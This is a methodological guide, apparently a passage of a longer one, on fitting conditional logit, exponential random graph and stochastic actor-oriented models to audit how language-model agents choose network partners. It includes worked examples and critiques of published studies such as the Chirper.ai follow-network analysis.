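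The same comparison casts doubt on a result for Llama 3 in the company network. Its homophily weight appears to change from −0.36 with random lists to 1.05 with the recommender's lists. But the marginal effect for the random lists is positive, and it should have the same sign as the weight. One of the two signs must be wrong, so the weight may not have changed sign between the two kinds of list.

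Some of the log-likelihoods don't fit the stated number of choices either. Guessing at random among 15 candidates 2,000 times gives a log-likelihood of −5,416. A model fitted to the same choices can't do worse, because setting all its weights to zero is equivalent to guessing at random. Yet the table lists −8,157 for GPT-3.5 on UChicago30, where the stated sample is 2,000 choices.

Many of the standard errors look too small. When half of the candidates have a yes/no feature and the preference for it is weak, the standard error is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of choices, or 0.07 for the 769 choices on Caltech36. The features here are on a different scale, but the table's standard error of 0.005 for GPT-3.5's homophily is still hard to believe. Overgoor and colleagues had 26 times as many choices, yet the standard error of their shared-contact effect was 0.05.

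The standard errors may be too small because the preprint's formula divides by the number of choices, although the log-likelihood already includes them all. On Caltech36, that would make the errors about 28 times too small. The duplicated row is consistent with this, since the standard errors in one copy are about 41 times those in the other, and 41 is about the square root of Swarthmore42's 1,659 choices. However, multiplying the errors back up is not a safe correction, because the larger copy has a standard error of 0.78 for homophily, which seems too high for that many choices. It is better to refit the model, since the code and data are public.

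For now, the large homophily weights are credible as a broad pattern because they recur across models and networks. The significance stars are unreliable, especially for small weights such as −0.09 for triadic closure in Andorra.

### Evidence from newer studies

The models in the table are now old, and no one seems to have directly repeated the work with current ones. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert collected more than a million choices from random lists, which would suit this analysis well. However, they report assortativity instead of choice weights, and their models, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, are also out of date.

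Zhang and Krishnamurthy trained a scoring formula on agents' decisions about whom to connect with. The formula combines how relevant a potential partner's information is to the task with how prominent the partner already is, and it predicted how the network developed. But agents in their testbed judged one contact at a time, so there are no lists of rejected candidates to compare with the chosen ones. To learn how a current model chooses, an auditor will have to collect new choices.

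### From single choices to a whole network

A conditional logit takes the network at the moment of each choice as given, but every new tie changes the counts that later choosers see. A popularity weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't show whether a few agents will come to dominate a society. To find out, the auditor has to simulate many choices in sequence with the fitted weights. The simulation also needs rules for who chooses next and which candidates they see. *Mixed Logit Models and Network Formation* (2020) calls this the network process and treats it separately from the choice itself. If that process favours prominent types of agent, as in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's testbed, such agents can extend their lead even if choosers ignore prominence.

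The model also can't be fitted properly without the choice sets, which outsiders studying a live platform usually don't have. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), which examined the follow network on Chirper.ai, instead compared pairs of accounts in the same community with random pairs. Accounts in the same community posted more similar content, but the comparison can't show whether they chose each other because of that similarity. A SAOM applies the same choice formula to tie changes between snapshots, which requires assumptions about the choices made in between. An auditor with only one snapshot has to start from the pattern of ties in the whole network.

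## Fitting an exponential random graph model

An analyst who has a finished network but no record of the rejected candidates can fit an exponential random graph model (ERGM), which compares that network with all the others the same agents could have formed.

### From the formula to the odds of one tie

The analyst first decides which patterns to count, such as ties, mutual pairs and ties within a group. If *g*₁(*y*), *g*₂(*y*) and so on are these counts in a network *y*, the model gives that network the probability

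*P*(*y*) = exp[θ₁*g*₁(*y*) + θ₂*g*₂(*y*) + …] / κ(θ)

The coefficients θ are the weights of the patterns. The divisor κ(θ) is the sum of the numerator over every possible network, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With 100 agents, there are 9,900 possible directed ties and therefore 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ possible networks, a number with almost 3,000 digits, so no computer can add up the numerator over all of them.

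The chance of a single tie doesn't depend on κ. Take two networks that differ only in whether agent *i* has a tie to agent *j*. Dividing the probability of the network with the tie by that of the network without it cancels κ, and the logarithm of the result is

log [*P*(tie) / *P*(no tie)] = θ₁Δ₁ + θ₂Δ₂ + …

Here Δ₁ is the amount the tie adds to the first count while the rest of the network stays the same. *ergm 4* (Krivitsky, Morris and colleagues, 2022), which describes the standard software for these models, calls it a change statistic.

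Suppose the coefficients are −3 for ties, 1.5 for mutual pairs and 0.8 for ties within a group. Every new tie raises the tie count by one, so the log-odds of a tie start at −3. If the candidate is in the agent's group, the tie also raises the within-group count by one, which adds 0.8 to the log-odds. If the candidate has chosen the agent, the tie completes a mutual pair, which adds 1.5.

| Candidate | Log-odds | Chance of a tie |
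|---|---|---|
| Other group, has not chosen the agent | −3 | 4.7% |
| Same group, has not chosen the agent | −3 + 0.8 = −2.2 | 10.0% |
| Other group, has chosen the agent | −3 + 1.5 = −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Same group, has chosen the agent | −3 + 0.8 + 1.5 = −0.7 | 33.2% |

Belonging to the same group multiplies the odds of a tie by exp(0.8), or 2.2, in both cases. Across the whole network, these coefficients produce on average 13.0% of the possible ties within groups and 5.5% of those between groups, which is a higher odds ratio of 2.6. The ratio is higher because agents return many of the ties they receive, so a preference for the same group produces extra ties in both directions. An analyst who left out the mutual term would attribute all of the 2.6 to homophily.

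A single snapshot also doesn't show which tie in a mutual pair came first. The 33.2% applies to a candidate that has a tie to the agent in the same snapshot, whether or not that tie came first.

### Terms for the five tendencies

| Tendency | What the term adds up | Name in the software | Sign that indicates the tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily by group | Ties within a group | nodematch | Positive |
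| Homophily by a numerical trait | The difference between the two agents, over all ties | absdiff | Negative |
| Reciprocity | Pairs with ties in both directions | mutual | Positive |
| Popularity effect | Agents, weighted by their number of incoming ties | gwidegree | Negative |
| Status effect | The rank of the chosen agent, over all ties | nodeicov | Positive |
| Triadic closure | Ties, weighted by the number of contacts the two agents share | gwesp | Positive |

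The homophily term accounts for group sizes. Kilaru and colleagues distinguish baseline homophily, the share of same-group ties that group sizes alone produce, from inbreeding homophily, the excess over that share. In the two-family example, 1,200 of the 4,900 possible ties within families exist, and 800 of the 5,000 possible ties between families. In a model with only an edges term, which counts all ties, and a same-family term, the same-family coefficient is 0.53, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.70. Like the raw 60% share of same-family ties, this coefficient doesn't show what produced the ties.

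A closure term helps separate a preference from the tendency to close triangles. To account for the search tool, the auditor needs to specify who could have met whom. The software can exclude impossible ties. Krivitsky and colleagues use this to model monogamous heterosexual relationships, where nobody has two partners or a partner of the same sex. An auditor with a log can likewise exclude candidates that a chooser never saw. If choosers saw nearly everyone at least once, the auditor can add a term for the number of times each candidate appeared.

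The popularity term is easy to misread. Its formula is

e^α Σₖ [1 − (1 − e^−α)^*k*] *D*ₖ

where *D*ₖ is the number of agents with *k* incoming ties and α controls how quickly the weights level off. From this it follows that one more tie to an agent that already has *k* adds (1 − e^−α)^*k*. With α at 0.5, an agent's first tie adds 1, the second 0.39 and the third 0.15. A positive coefficient therefore favours candidates with few ties, and only a negative one indicates a popularity effect. Published studies differ on this. The glossary of *Modeling the live-pig trade network in Georgia* correctly notes that the term for total ties gives high-degree nodes a negative weight, whereas *Research on the evolution of biotechnology cooperation networks* describes it as the tendency of organisations to gather more partners.

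The value of α also matters. At 0.5, the model can hardly distinguish between a tie to an agent with five clients and a tie to one with 40, because both add almost nothing to the statistic. At 3, the first adds 0.77 and the second adds 0.13.

The status term should use only the rank of the chosen agent. *Analysis of the global trade network using exponential random graph models* defines the general-purpose version as the sum of both agents' values, so it also rises if high-ranking agents choose more partners. A separate term for the chooser's rank controls for that.

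The closure term, gwesp, uses the same formula as the popularity term but counts ties whose two agents share *k* contacts. With α at 0.5, a tie counts as 1 if the agents share one contact, 1.39 if they share two and 1.55 if they share three, but never more than 1.65. In a directed network, the analyst also has to decide which shared contacts count. If an agent hires the translator its editor uses, the editor is the shared contact, and the path runs from the agent to the editor to the translator.

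### Estimation by simulation

Since κ is out of reach, the software finds the best-fitting coefficients by simulating networks from trial values.

To simulate a network, the software picks a possible tie and proposes to add it, or to remove it if it exists. If the change would make the network more probable, the software accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new network's probability divided by the current network's, which it calculates from the change statistics. After enough steps, the network is a random draw from the model, whatever the starting network. Most possible ties don't exist in a typical social network, so by default the software makes half of its proposals from the existing ties to avoid wasting steps.

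The fitting procedure then compares the average counts in many simulated networks with the observed counts, adjusts the coefficients to reduce the difference, and simulates again. It stops when the remaining difference is small enough to ignore.

Fitting the model is quick for a society of a few hundred agents. Schmid and Desmarais (2017), in *Exponential Random Graph Models with Big Networks*, needed 14 seconds for a friendship network of about 200 pupils. But Resch and Handcock (2026), in *Assessing variational likelihood estimation in network formation models*, needed about 300 minutes for a network of 2,000 nodes. Faster simulation methods exist, such as the one in *Fast Maximum Likelihood Estimation via Equilibrium Expectation for Large Network Data* (Byshkin, Stivala and colleagues, 2018).

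### The pseudo-likelihood shortcut

Resch and Handcock fitted a model to the same 2,000-node network in 1.2 minutes with maximum pseudo-likelihood, which involves no simulation. This method lists every possible tie, records whether it exists, and computes its change statistics from the rest of the observed network. An ordinary logistic regression of tie existence on the change statistics then gives the coefficients.

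If the ties are independent, as in a model with only edges and same-group terms, the result is exact. With a mutual term, the regression uses the tie from A to B to predict the tie from B to A, and vice versa, so it counts some of the same information twice. Closure terms cause the same problem on a larger scale, because each tie affects the shared contacts of many pairs. This double counting tends to make the standard errors too small.

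The difference can reverse a conclusion. Schmid and Desmarais modelled a network of 2,635 bills in the US Senate, linked by similar lists of sponsors. Pseudo-likelihood gave the popularity coefficient as 0.108 with a standard error of 0.006, which makes it look overwhelmingly significant. Simulation gave 0.124 with a standard error of 0.064, which is not significant at the usual level. For bills from the same party, both methods gave 1.440 with a standard error of 0.015. (Xu and Reinert (2021), in *A Stein Goodness-of-fit Test for Exponential Random Graph Models*, later found that the model as a whole doesn't fit this network.)

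Schmid and Desmarais propose a parametric bootstrap as a remedy. The analyst simulates 500 networks from the fitted model, fits each one again by pseudo-likelihood, and uses the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval. In tests on two simulated school friendship networks, these intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, as they should. The refits can run in parallel, so with three or more processor cores the bootstrap was faster than estimation by simulation. The current software also offers a direct correction to the standard errors.

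Neither remedy improves the coefficients themselves. Resch and Handcock note that pseudo-likelihood loses the most accuracy on terms such as closure, and relatively little on homophily. In one of their tests, networks of 100 nodes should have contained 118 triangles on average. Networks generated from the simulation-based coefficients matched that average, but those generated from the pseudo-likelihood coefficients averaged 937, because a few of the 1,000 fits produced extreme networks. For an audit of a few hundred agents, there is little reason to use pseudo-likelihood except as a starting point for the simulation.

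### When the model collapses

Models that represent closure in the obvious way, by counting triangles, often fail. *Efficient Bayesian inference for exponential random graph models* (2015) gives an example with 30 nodes, undirected ties, and coefficients of −3 for ties and 1.2 for triangles. Two nodes with no shared contact have a 4.7% chance of a tie. Each shared contact adds 1.2 to the log-odds, so the chance is 35% with two, 65% with three and 95% with five. Every new tie also gives other pairs a shared contact, which makes further ties more likely. *Exponential-Family Random Graph Models for Valued Networks* (2011) calls this process an "avalanche" that ends with nearly all nodes tied to each other.

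Lowering the coefficient on ties to make them rarer doesn't solve the problem, because the model then produces a mix of nearly empty and nearly full networks. Their average number of ties can match that of the observed network even though none of them resembles it. Researchers call this degeneracy. They had seen it in simulations long before *Estimating and understanding exponential random graph models* (2011) gave the first rigorous proofs, which cover only dense networks.

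Pseudo-likelihood estimates can look reasonable even when the model has this problem. In the 30-node example the coefficients were −3.08 and 0.95, but networks simulated near those values were typically fully connected, and an algorithm that started from them didn't converge. *On the Geometry of Discrete Exponential Families* (2009) lists symptoms of the problem that include slow or failed convergence and a model in which only a handful of different networks have more than negligible probability.

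Analysts can check for degeneracy by simulating networks from the fitted model and plotting their counts. If the model is not degenerate, the counts form a single peak around the observed values and don't drift as the simulation runs. *Forge* runs a quick version of this check on every candidate model by comparing the share of possible ties that exist in the simulated and observed networks. It also bans the triangle term and uses gwesp, in which each additional shared contact counts for less than the one before.

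Two other remedies limit the feedback. The first is to confine the dependence between ties to blocks of nodes. *Exponential-Family Models of Random Graphs* (2017) traces this approach back to work from 1990. It suits agents that work in separate teams, because closure in one team then can't spread to the next. The second is a tapered ERGM, which penalizes networks whose counts are far from typical. With it, Resch and Handcock could keep the triangle term even in networks with 50% more triangles than in their original test. If a closure model still fails after these changes, the auditor shouldn't just drop closure and report the new model's homophily coefficient, since that coefficient may then include the effect of closure.

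### Modelling successive networks

An ERGM for one snapshot can't show whether ties within a family are common because agents form them more often or because they last longer. Krivitsky and Handcock (2010), in *A Separable Model for Dynamic Networks*, introduced the separable temporal ERGM, or STERGM, to tell the two apart. It takes two successive networks and derives two more from them. The formation network contains every tie that exists in at least one of the two, and the persistence network contains only the ties that exist in both. Each gets its own ERGM, and the probability of the new network given the old one is the product of the two:

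*P*(new | old) = *P*(formation network | old) × *P*(persistence network | old)

The formation model treats existing ties as fixed and estimates which new ones form. The persistence model estimates which existing ties survive. Multiplying their probabilities assumes that new ties and lost ties don't influence each other between one snapshot and the next. This is doubtful if an agent drops one partner to make room for another, although shorter intervals between snapshots reduce the problem.

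The formation and persistence models can contain different terms. *Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games* (2025) mentions the case of homophily in formation but not in persistence, which would describe agents that hire within their family but keep whoever works well. Many papers call the persistence model the dissolution model, which is misleading because a positive coefficient in it means that ties last longer, as *Tempus Volat, Hora Fugit* (2019) warns.

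Krivitsky and Handcock fitted the model to friendships in a Dutch school class, recorded four times, three months apart. The odds that a pupil would start naming another as a friend were 4 times as high if the other had already named them, and the odds that they would keep doing so were almost 15 times as high. Having attended the same primary school nearly doubled the odds of a new friendship but had no clear effect on whether it lasted. They left out a planned popularity term because it was almost perfectly correlated with the number of ties, and an audit of a small society may have to leave it out for the same reason.

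### Gendered language on Chirper.ai

The largest published application to AI agents is the Chirper.ai study. Of 74,889 accounts, Fadaei and colleagues kept the 20,080 that posted mainly in English and had written at least 100 posts. They built 52 weekly networks from May 2023 to April 2024, each containing all follows made up to that week. The last has 824,505 ties, or about 41 per agent. GPT-4o-mini scored the agents' language each week from 0 (most masculine-coded) to 100 (most feminine-coded). In a check on 1,000 human Twitter users, scores of this kind matched the recorded gender 84% of the time.

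They then fitted a formation-only STERGM to seven successive windows. The first six windows were eight weeks long and the last was four. The model's three terms are edges, mutual ties, and the absolute difference between two agents' scores, measured in standard deviations. An odds ratio below 1 for this difference indicates homophily.

In weeks 1 to 8 the odds ratio was 0.825, so each standard deviation of difference lowered the odds of a new follow by 17.5%. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two random agents differ by about 1.1 standard deviations, and a candidate with exactly the chooser's score had about 1.24 times the odds of a typical one, a modest preference for similar accounts. In weeks 9 to 16 the odds ratio was slightly above 1 but not significant. In weeks 17 to 32 it was above 1 and significant, which suggests a weak preference for dissimilar accounts, and towards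 the end of the year it was below 1 again.

Fadaei and colleagues conclude that similarity matters most while a network is young and sparse. An auditor would have several reasons to doubt this.

The platform moved from OpenAI's models to open-source ones around July 2023. Weeks 9 to 16 ran from 26 June to 20 August, so the homophily disappeared at about the time the agents' models changed. The change of models could explain the shift just as well as the growth of the network does. Which models ran later is also unclear, because the supplement names Claude 3.7 as the main one during the study, but Anthropic released it in February 2025, ten months after the data end. The results therefore can't be attributed to any particular model.

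**Missing terms.** The STERGM has no term for closure or popularity, even though the study shows that the network is much more clustered than its randomised versions and that a minority of accounts have most of the followers. As in the two-family example, closure among accounts that are already similar could be mistaken for homophily. Leaving out popularity could bias the result in either direction. For example, if the most popular accounts in some weeks wrote in an unusually masculine or feminine style, agents that followed them because they were popular would seem to prefer dissimilar accounts.

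**Choice sets.** The platform offered each agent a small set of possible actions at a time, typically based on recent activity. The model instead assumes that an agent could have followed any active account it didn't already follow. The odds ratio therefore reflects both the platform's selection and the agents' choices.

The platform's instructions included the option to unfollow accounts, but the data don't record when agents used it. Some of the 824,505 ties may therefore have ended long before week 52. The paper's discussion describes agents as more likely to "form and maintain" ties with similar accounts, but without a persistence model, it has no evidence about whether agents maintain those ties.

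When an agent had no score for a week because it hadn't posted, the study used its most recent earlier score or, if there was none, its next later one. A later score may already reflect the influence of accounts the agent followed in the meantime.

**Standard errors.** The study relied on pseudo-likelihood alone. That probably matters less here than in a model with closure, because new ties depend on each other only through the mutual term, which links the two ties within a pair. A bigger problem is that the model treats up to 400 million pairs of agents as independent, although each agent appears in thousands of them. An agent that follows 200 accounts in a week therefore counts as 200 separate observations. The weak preference for dissimilar accounts in weeks 17 to 32 may not be statistically significant once the analysis allows for this dependence.

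The supplement compares the network's assortativity with that of randomised networks and reports diagnostics for a separate analysis of influence, but it contains no test of the STERGM's fit. The model would probably have failed such a test because, apart from returned follows, it spreads new ties almost evenly among accounts with similar scores and so has no mechanism for producing popular accounts or clusters.

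The same data would support a better model. Each account's follower count in the previous week and the number of contacts each pair then shared are known before the new ties form, so an analyst can add both as fixed features without making the new ties depend on each other. Pseudo-likelihood is then exact, except where two agents follow each other in the same week. It is feasible at this scale if the analyst keeps every new tie but only a weighted random sample of the pairs that stayed unconnected. Resch and Handcock fitted networks of 10,000 nodes this way in about two hours. Resampling whole agents instead of pairs would give more realistic standard errors, and using time windows that don't straddle July 2023 would avoid mixing the old and new models. To separate the agents' preferences from the platform's selection, the analyst would still need a record of the accounts the platform offered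 them.

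## Fitting a stochastic actor-oriented model

An auditor who has several snapshots of a network, but no record of the choices made between them, can fit a stochastic actor-oriented model (SAOM). The model simulates the missing choices, using almost the same formula as the conditional logit. No one seems to have published a SAOM of ties that language-model agents chose, or a relational event model, a similar model for time-stamped messages. The nearest published work is the STERGM that Fadaei and colleagues fitted to Chirper.ai. Experience with SAOMs therefore comes from networks of people, organisations and countries, and some of the model's assumptions suit agents badly.

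### From one wave to the next

The model takes the first snapshot, or wave, as given and explains later changes as the result of many small, unobserved steps. At each step, one agent can add one outgoing tie, drop one or change nothing. *Manual for RSiena* (Ripley, Snijders and colleagues, 2026), the guide to the standard software, calls such a step a ministep.

An agent's rate determines how often it gets these chances on average. In the simplest version, all agents share one rate for each period between waves. If 100 agents each have a rate of 8, about 800 chances arise in the period, and each is equally likely to go to any agent. The waiting time between chances follows an exponential distribution, with an average here of 1/800 of the period. Rates can also differ between agents. On Moltbook, Hou and Ji found that a small group of agents started an exceptionally large number of interactions.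 When some agents have far more outgoing ties than others, Ripley and colleagues suggest letting an agent's rate depend on how many it has.

The rate measures how many chances each agent gets to change a tie between waves. It is usually higher than the observed number of changes per agent, because an agent can let a chance pass, or add a tie and drop it again before the next wave.

What an agent does with a chance depends on the evaluation function, which scores the agent's position in a network *x*:

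*f*ᵢ(*x*) = β₁*s*ᵢ₁(*x*) + β₂*s*ᵢ₂(*x*) + …

Each *s* counts something about agent *i*'s own outgoing ties, such as how many there are or how many of them the other side returns. The weights β are the same for all agents. When agent *i* gets a chance, the probability that it turns the network into *x*′ is

*P*(*x*′) = exp[*f*ᵢ(*x*′)] / Σ exp[*f*ᵢ(*x*″)]

The sum covers every network that the agent could produce in one step, including the current one. In a society of 100 agents, the agent can make one of 99 changes or no change, so the sum has 100 terms. Only differences in score matter, so the analyst can set the score of the current network to zero.

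Snijders and Pickup (2016) show in *Stochastic Actor-Oriented Models for Network Dynamics* that these probabilities would result if an agent added random noise to each option's score and picked the option with the highest total. The model describes the agent's pattern of choices and doesn't require that the agent make them this way.

### One step worked through

Suppose the weights are −2 for each outgoing tie (density), 1.5 for each returned tie (reciprocity) and 0.5 for each tie within the agent's group. An agent with no outgoing ties gets a chance to make one and has three candidates.

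| Option | Change in score | exp(change) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a tie to A (same group, has chosen the agent) | −2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 0 | 1.00 | 35% |
| Add a tie to B (same group only) | −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 | 0.22 | 8% |
| Add a tie to C (has chosen the agent only) | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 | 0.61 | 21% |
| No change | 0 | 1.00 | 35% |

The same weights determine which ties end. Suppose the agent chose B. Dropping B at its next chance would raise the agent's score by 1.5, and the probability that it does so is 63%. If B has since formed a tie to the agent, dropping B no longer raises the score, and the probability falls to 28%. The model therefore lets agents react to each other's changes between waves.

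The density weight must be set according to the number of candidates. With the weights above, an agent facing 99 candidates, 49 of them in its own group and none with a tie to it, would keep its ties unchanged only about 5% of the time. The same coefficient can therefore produce different changes in probability, as *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) points out.

The software offers an effect for each of the five tendencies, and a positive weight always indicates the tendency.

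| Tendency | What the effect adds up for each agent | Name in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily by group | Its ties to agents in its own group | Same covariate |
| Homophily by a numerical trait | Its similarity to each agent it has chosen | Covariate similarity |
| Reciprocity | Its ties that the other agent returns | Reciprocity |
| Popularity effect | The square root of each chosen agent's number of incoming ties | In-degree popularity (square root version) |
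| Status effect | The rank of each chosen agent | Covariate alter |
| Triadic closure | Ties between the agents it has chosen | Transitive triplets |

For example, if the popularity weight is 0.3, a tie to an agent that already has 15 clients adds 0.3 × √16 = 1.2, and a tie to one that has three adds 0.3 × √4 = 0.6. The chooser is then 1.8 times as likely to pick the busier agent, if the two are otherwise equal.

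Ripley and colleagues recommend starting with density, reciprocity, closure and several effects based on numbers of ties, which also give some protection if the analyst has left out a relevant attribute. For networks of more than 100 actors, they consider it especially important to include who had the opportunity to meet. To measure this opportunity, an auditor can count how often each candidate appeared on each chooser's lists, as with an ERGM.

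### Estimating the weights

The waves don't show the individual steps, so the software can't add up the log-probabilities of the choices, as it does when it has a log of every choice. Instead, it usually uses the method of moments, which, as in an ERGM, looks for weights that make simulated networks match the observed ones. Each weight has one statistic to match. For reciprocity, this is the number of returned ties at the end of a period, and for the rate, the number of ties that changed.

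*Network modeling* (Amati, Lerner and Nick, 2012) describes the simulation, which starts from the first wave with a clock at zero. The software draws a waiting time, picks an agent at random, and picks one of that agent's options using the formula above. It then updates the network, moves the clock forward, and repeats these steps until the period ends.

RSiena runs many such simulations in three phases. First, it roughly measures how each statistic responds to each weight. In the second phase, it adjusts provisional weights slightly after each simulation. Because each simulated network is a random draw, any one adjustment may go in the wrong direction, so the software makes many adjustments and gradually reduces their size. In the last phase, it keeps the weights fixed and simulates many more networks, 1,000 in the manual's example, to calculate standard errors and check how closely the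 simulated statistics match the observed ones.

For this check, the software divides each statistic's average deviation from its observed value by the standard deviation across the simulations. Ripley and colleagues want this ratio to be below 0.1 in absolute value for every statistic, and below 0.25 for the weighted combination with the largest ratio. In their example, the number of three-agent cycles is off by 0.54 on average, with a standard deviation of 14.57, which gives a ratio of 0.04. The largest ratio for any combination is 0.16, so the model has converged.

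Convergence means only that the simulations match the statistics used to fit the model. The weights may still be imprecise. In the same example, the weight for similarity in smoking is 0.44, with a standard error of 0.26, so the true value could well be zero.

If a model hasn't converged, the analyst restarts the estimation from the last set of weights. *What to do if estimation is difficult* (2025) advises repeating this as long as the overall ratio keeps falling. If the problem persists, the cause is often how the model is specified. It may leave out who could meet whom, fail to account for a few agents with extreme numbers of ties, or include two effects that explain the same pattern.

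This method cannot separate some effects. Suppose that agents with many incoming ties also have many outgoing ones. Being chosen often may lead agents to make more ties, or agents may prefer candidates that have made many ties. The statistic for the first explanation multiplies each agent's number of incoming ties by its number of outgoing ties and adds up the results. The statistic for the second takes the agent at the receiving end of each tie and adds up those agents' outgoing ties. If an agent has five incoming ties, its outgoing ties are counted five times, so the two totals are always identical. Ripley and colleagues advise choosing between the two effects on theoretical grounds. If the agents' choices were logged, an auditor can test the second explanation directly, because only that one affects which candidate an agent picks from a list.

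### How much the network should change

The analyst estimates the weights from the differences between waves, so two nearly identical waves provide little information. If the waves differ too much, the first one hardly influences the result, and the analyst is more or less fitting a model to a single snapshot.

The usual measure of stability is the Jaccard index, the number of ties that exist in both waves divided by the number that exist in at least one. Ripley and colleagues consider values of 0.3 and above good, say that values below 0.2 may cause difficulties, and call values below 0.1 "quite low indeed". If 100 agents have ten ties each in both waves, about 460 of the original 1,000 ties survive at an index of 0.3, and about 180 at 0.1. A low index is not a problem if it comes mainly from growth, as in a follow network where hardly anyone unfollows.

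The right spacing between waves depends partly on the model the agents run on. In free-form simulations by Alisch and colleagues, agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-4.5-Air kept more lasting partners than those running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. A spacing that suits one model may therefore be too short or too long for another. An auditor with timed records can calculate the index for several spacings before choosing one.

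Network size also limits the method, because the software has to score every possible partner at every simulated step. The political science applications that Snijders and Pickup reviewed had between 23 and 1,178 nodes. The Chirper.ai study has 20,080 accounts, far above that range.

### When attributes change too

An extension of the model covers changes in attributes, such as writing style, alongside changes in ties. Agents get separate chances to change a tie and to change an attribute, each with its own rate and evaluation function. When an agent gets a chance to change an attribute, it can move up one category, move down one or stay where it is. The attribute's evaluation function can include, for example, how similar the agent is to its contacts. The simulation interleaves the two kinds of change, so each can affect the other.

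A positive similarity weight in the function for ties indicates that agents choose similar partners, while one in the function for attributes indicates that they become more like their existing partners.

*Co-evolution of the global research collaboration network and the performance of nations* used this extension on data from 1993 to 2022. Countries whose research had more citation impact became more central in the network, and central countries also gained impact. Impact mattered more when countries chose distant partners and less when two countries shared a language. Whetsell and Yang attribute this to countries relying more on visible metrics when they have less direct information. An auditor could test whether reputation scores likewise matter less between agents that have worked together.

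The extension works best with a small number of categories, usually two to five, so an analyst would have to group Chirper.ai's 100-point language scores. It also assumes gradual change. If a vendor updates the model behind an agent, the agent's style may jump several categories at once. Treating that change as given is then safer than modeling it as a series of small steps.

### Whether the assumptions hold for agents

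Someone who builds a simulation can enforce several of the SAOM's assumptions. On a live platform, the auditor has to check whether they hold.

| Assumption | How a designer can enforce it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Only one tie changes at a time | Give agents turns and allow one change per turn | Agents that hire several partners at once or act in parallel |
| Agents don't coordinate | Block messages before tie choices | Messaging |
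| Only the present state matters | Switch off memory | Memory |
| Agents know the whole network | Put it in the prompt, which is practical only for small societies | Search tools and short lists |
| Agents have the same preferences | Use the same model, prompt and settings for all | Mixed models, or memories that diverge |
| Agents consider only the immediate result | Hard to enforce | Planning ahead |

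A SAOM assumes that agents change one tie at a time, but a single decision can change several ties. Leifeld and Cranmer (2015), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of the Temporal Exponential Random Graph Model*, give the example of an email to two people, which the server sends as two messages, one after the other, although the sender made one decision. An orchestrating agent may similarly hire a planner, a coder and a reviewer as a team. A SAOM treats this as three separate decisions, and other agents may make changes in between. In a simulation, having agents take turns prevents this problem, provided that each agent sees the network as it stands at the start of its turn.

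The model allows agents to react to existing ties but not to negotiate new ones. Leifeld and Cranmer give the example of NATO, whose founding members signed a single treaty in 1949. In a SAOM, they would have joined one by one, and opponents could have reacted in between. Agents that exchange messages can agree to hire each other or to form a closed group. The model would then attribute the resulting ties to reciprocity and closure, although no agent was responding to an existing tie. Blocking messages avoids this, but the results may not apply to a system that allows them. For ties that need consent, Snijders and Pickup describe versions of the model in which both sides take part in the decision.

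**The SAOM has no memory of past ties.** Suppose an agent hires a translator, gets poor work and ends the contract. By the next wave they have no tie, so the SAOM gives that translator the same chance of being hired as an otherwise similar one the agent has never met. Agents with memory may also return to partners that did well. In the two-family example, the operator launched each family separately, so most of an agent's early partners belong to its own family, and returning to them would look like homophily.

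Snijders and Pickup suggest two ways to relax this assumption. The analyst can add information from earlier periods, such as the number of jobs that two agents have done together, or model a second network alongside the first, such as the ratings that agents give each other. A related assumption is that the weights stay the same over time. A model update like the one on Chirper.ai violates this assumption even if the agents have no memory.

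**Knowledge of the network.** Amati and colleagues state that actors in the model have complete knowledge of the network. Leifeld and Cranmer find this hard to believe even for medium-sized networks. An agent needs to know only what the evaluation function counts. For reciprocity, it needs to know its own incoming ties, and for closure, it also needs to know the ties among its contacts and candidates. If the prompt never shows the agent those ties among others, and it can't learn about them another way, a positive closure weight can't come from a preference for shared contacts. A recommender that suggests contacts of contacts would be a more likely cause.

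An agent also can't choose a candidate that its software never offers, even if it knows about that candidate. RSiena can exclude impossible ties, but only for a whole period, so it can't reproduce a search tool that shows a different ten candidates at each choice.

**Equal preferences.** Agents with the same model, prompt and settings start with the same preferences, but these may gradually diverge as the agents form different memories. If a society mixes model families, the analyst can estimate separate weights for each family or let the weights vary by agent, as in *Stochastic Actor Oriented Model with Random Effects* (2023).

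A SAOM assumes that agents don't plan ahead. At each step, an agent compares networks that differ by one tie, without considering how others will respond. But an agent that reasons before acting might hire a well-connected broker it doesn't need now because the broker can introduce it to others later. Leifeld and Cranmer warn that ignoring such strategies can bias the weights. An auditor could instruct agents not to plan, but their compliance would be hard to verify, and the instruction would change the behaviour that the audit is supposed to measure.

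### How the model compares with ERGMs

SAOMs and ERGMs have similar formulas and can contain nearly the same effects. According to *Forms of Dependence* (Block, Stadtfeld and Snijders, 2019), the main difference is that an ERGM describes a network, while a SAOM describes transitions from one network to another. A SAOM can therefore represent an influence that affects only whether ties are created or only whether they are kept. For example, agents may be reluctant to drop a partner that has chosen them but no more likely to choose such a partner in the first place. RSiena allows separate weights for creating and keeping ties, although estimating both takes more data. A STERGM makes a similar distinction, but for changes between whole snapshots instead of single steps.

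SAOM and ERGM weights are not on the same scale. In a SAOM, a same-group weight of 0.5 makes an agent 1.65 times as likely to add a tie to a member of its group as to an otherwise identical outsider. It also makes dropping such a tie less likely by the same factor. Over many steps, if there are many candidates and all else is equal, these effects combine to make the odds that a tie exists about 2.7 times as high within the group as outside it. In an ERGM, a weight of 0.5 corresponds to odds only 1.65 times as high.

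SAOM weights describe single steps, so in principle they don't depend on the time between waves. Leifeld and Cranmer compared SAOMs with the temporal ERGM, the broader family that includes the STERGM. In a temporal ERGM, the weights on terms that link successive networks can depend strongly on the time between waves. SAOMs are therefore better suited to comparing a platform that publishes weekly snapshots with one that publishes monthly snapshots, provided the model describes the steps realistically.

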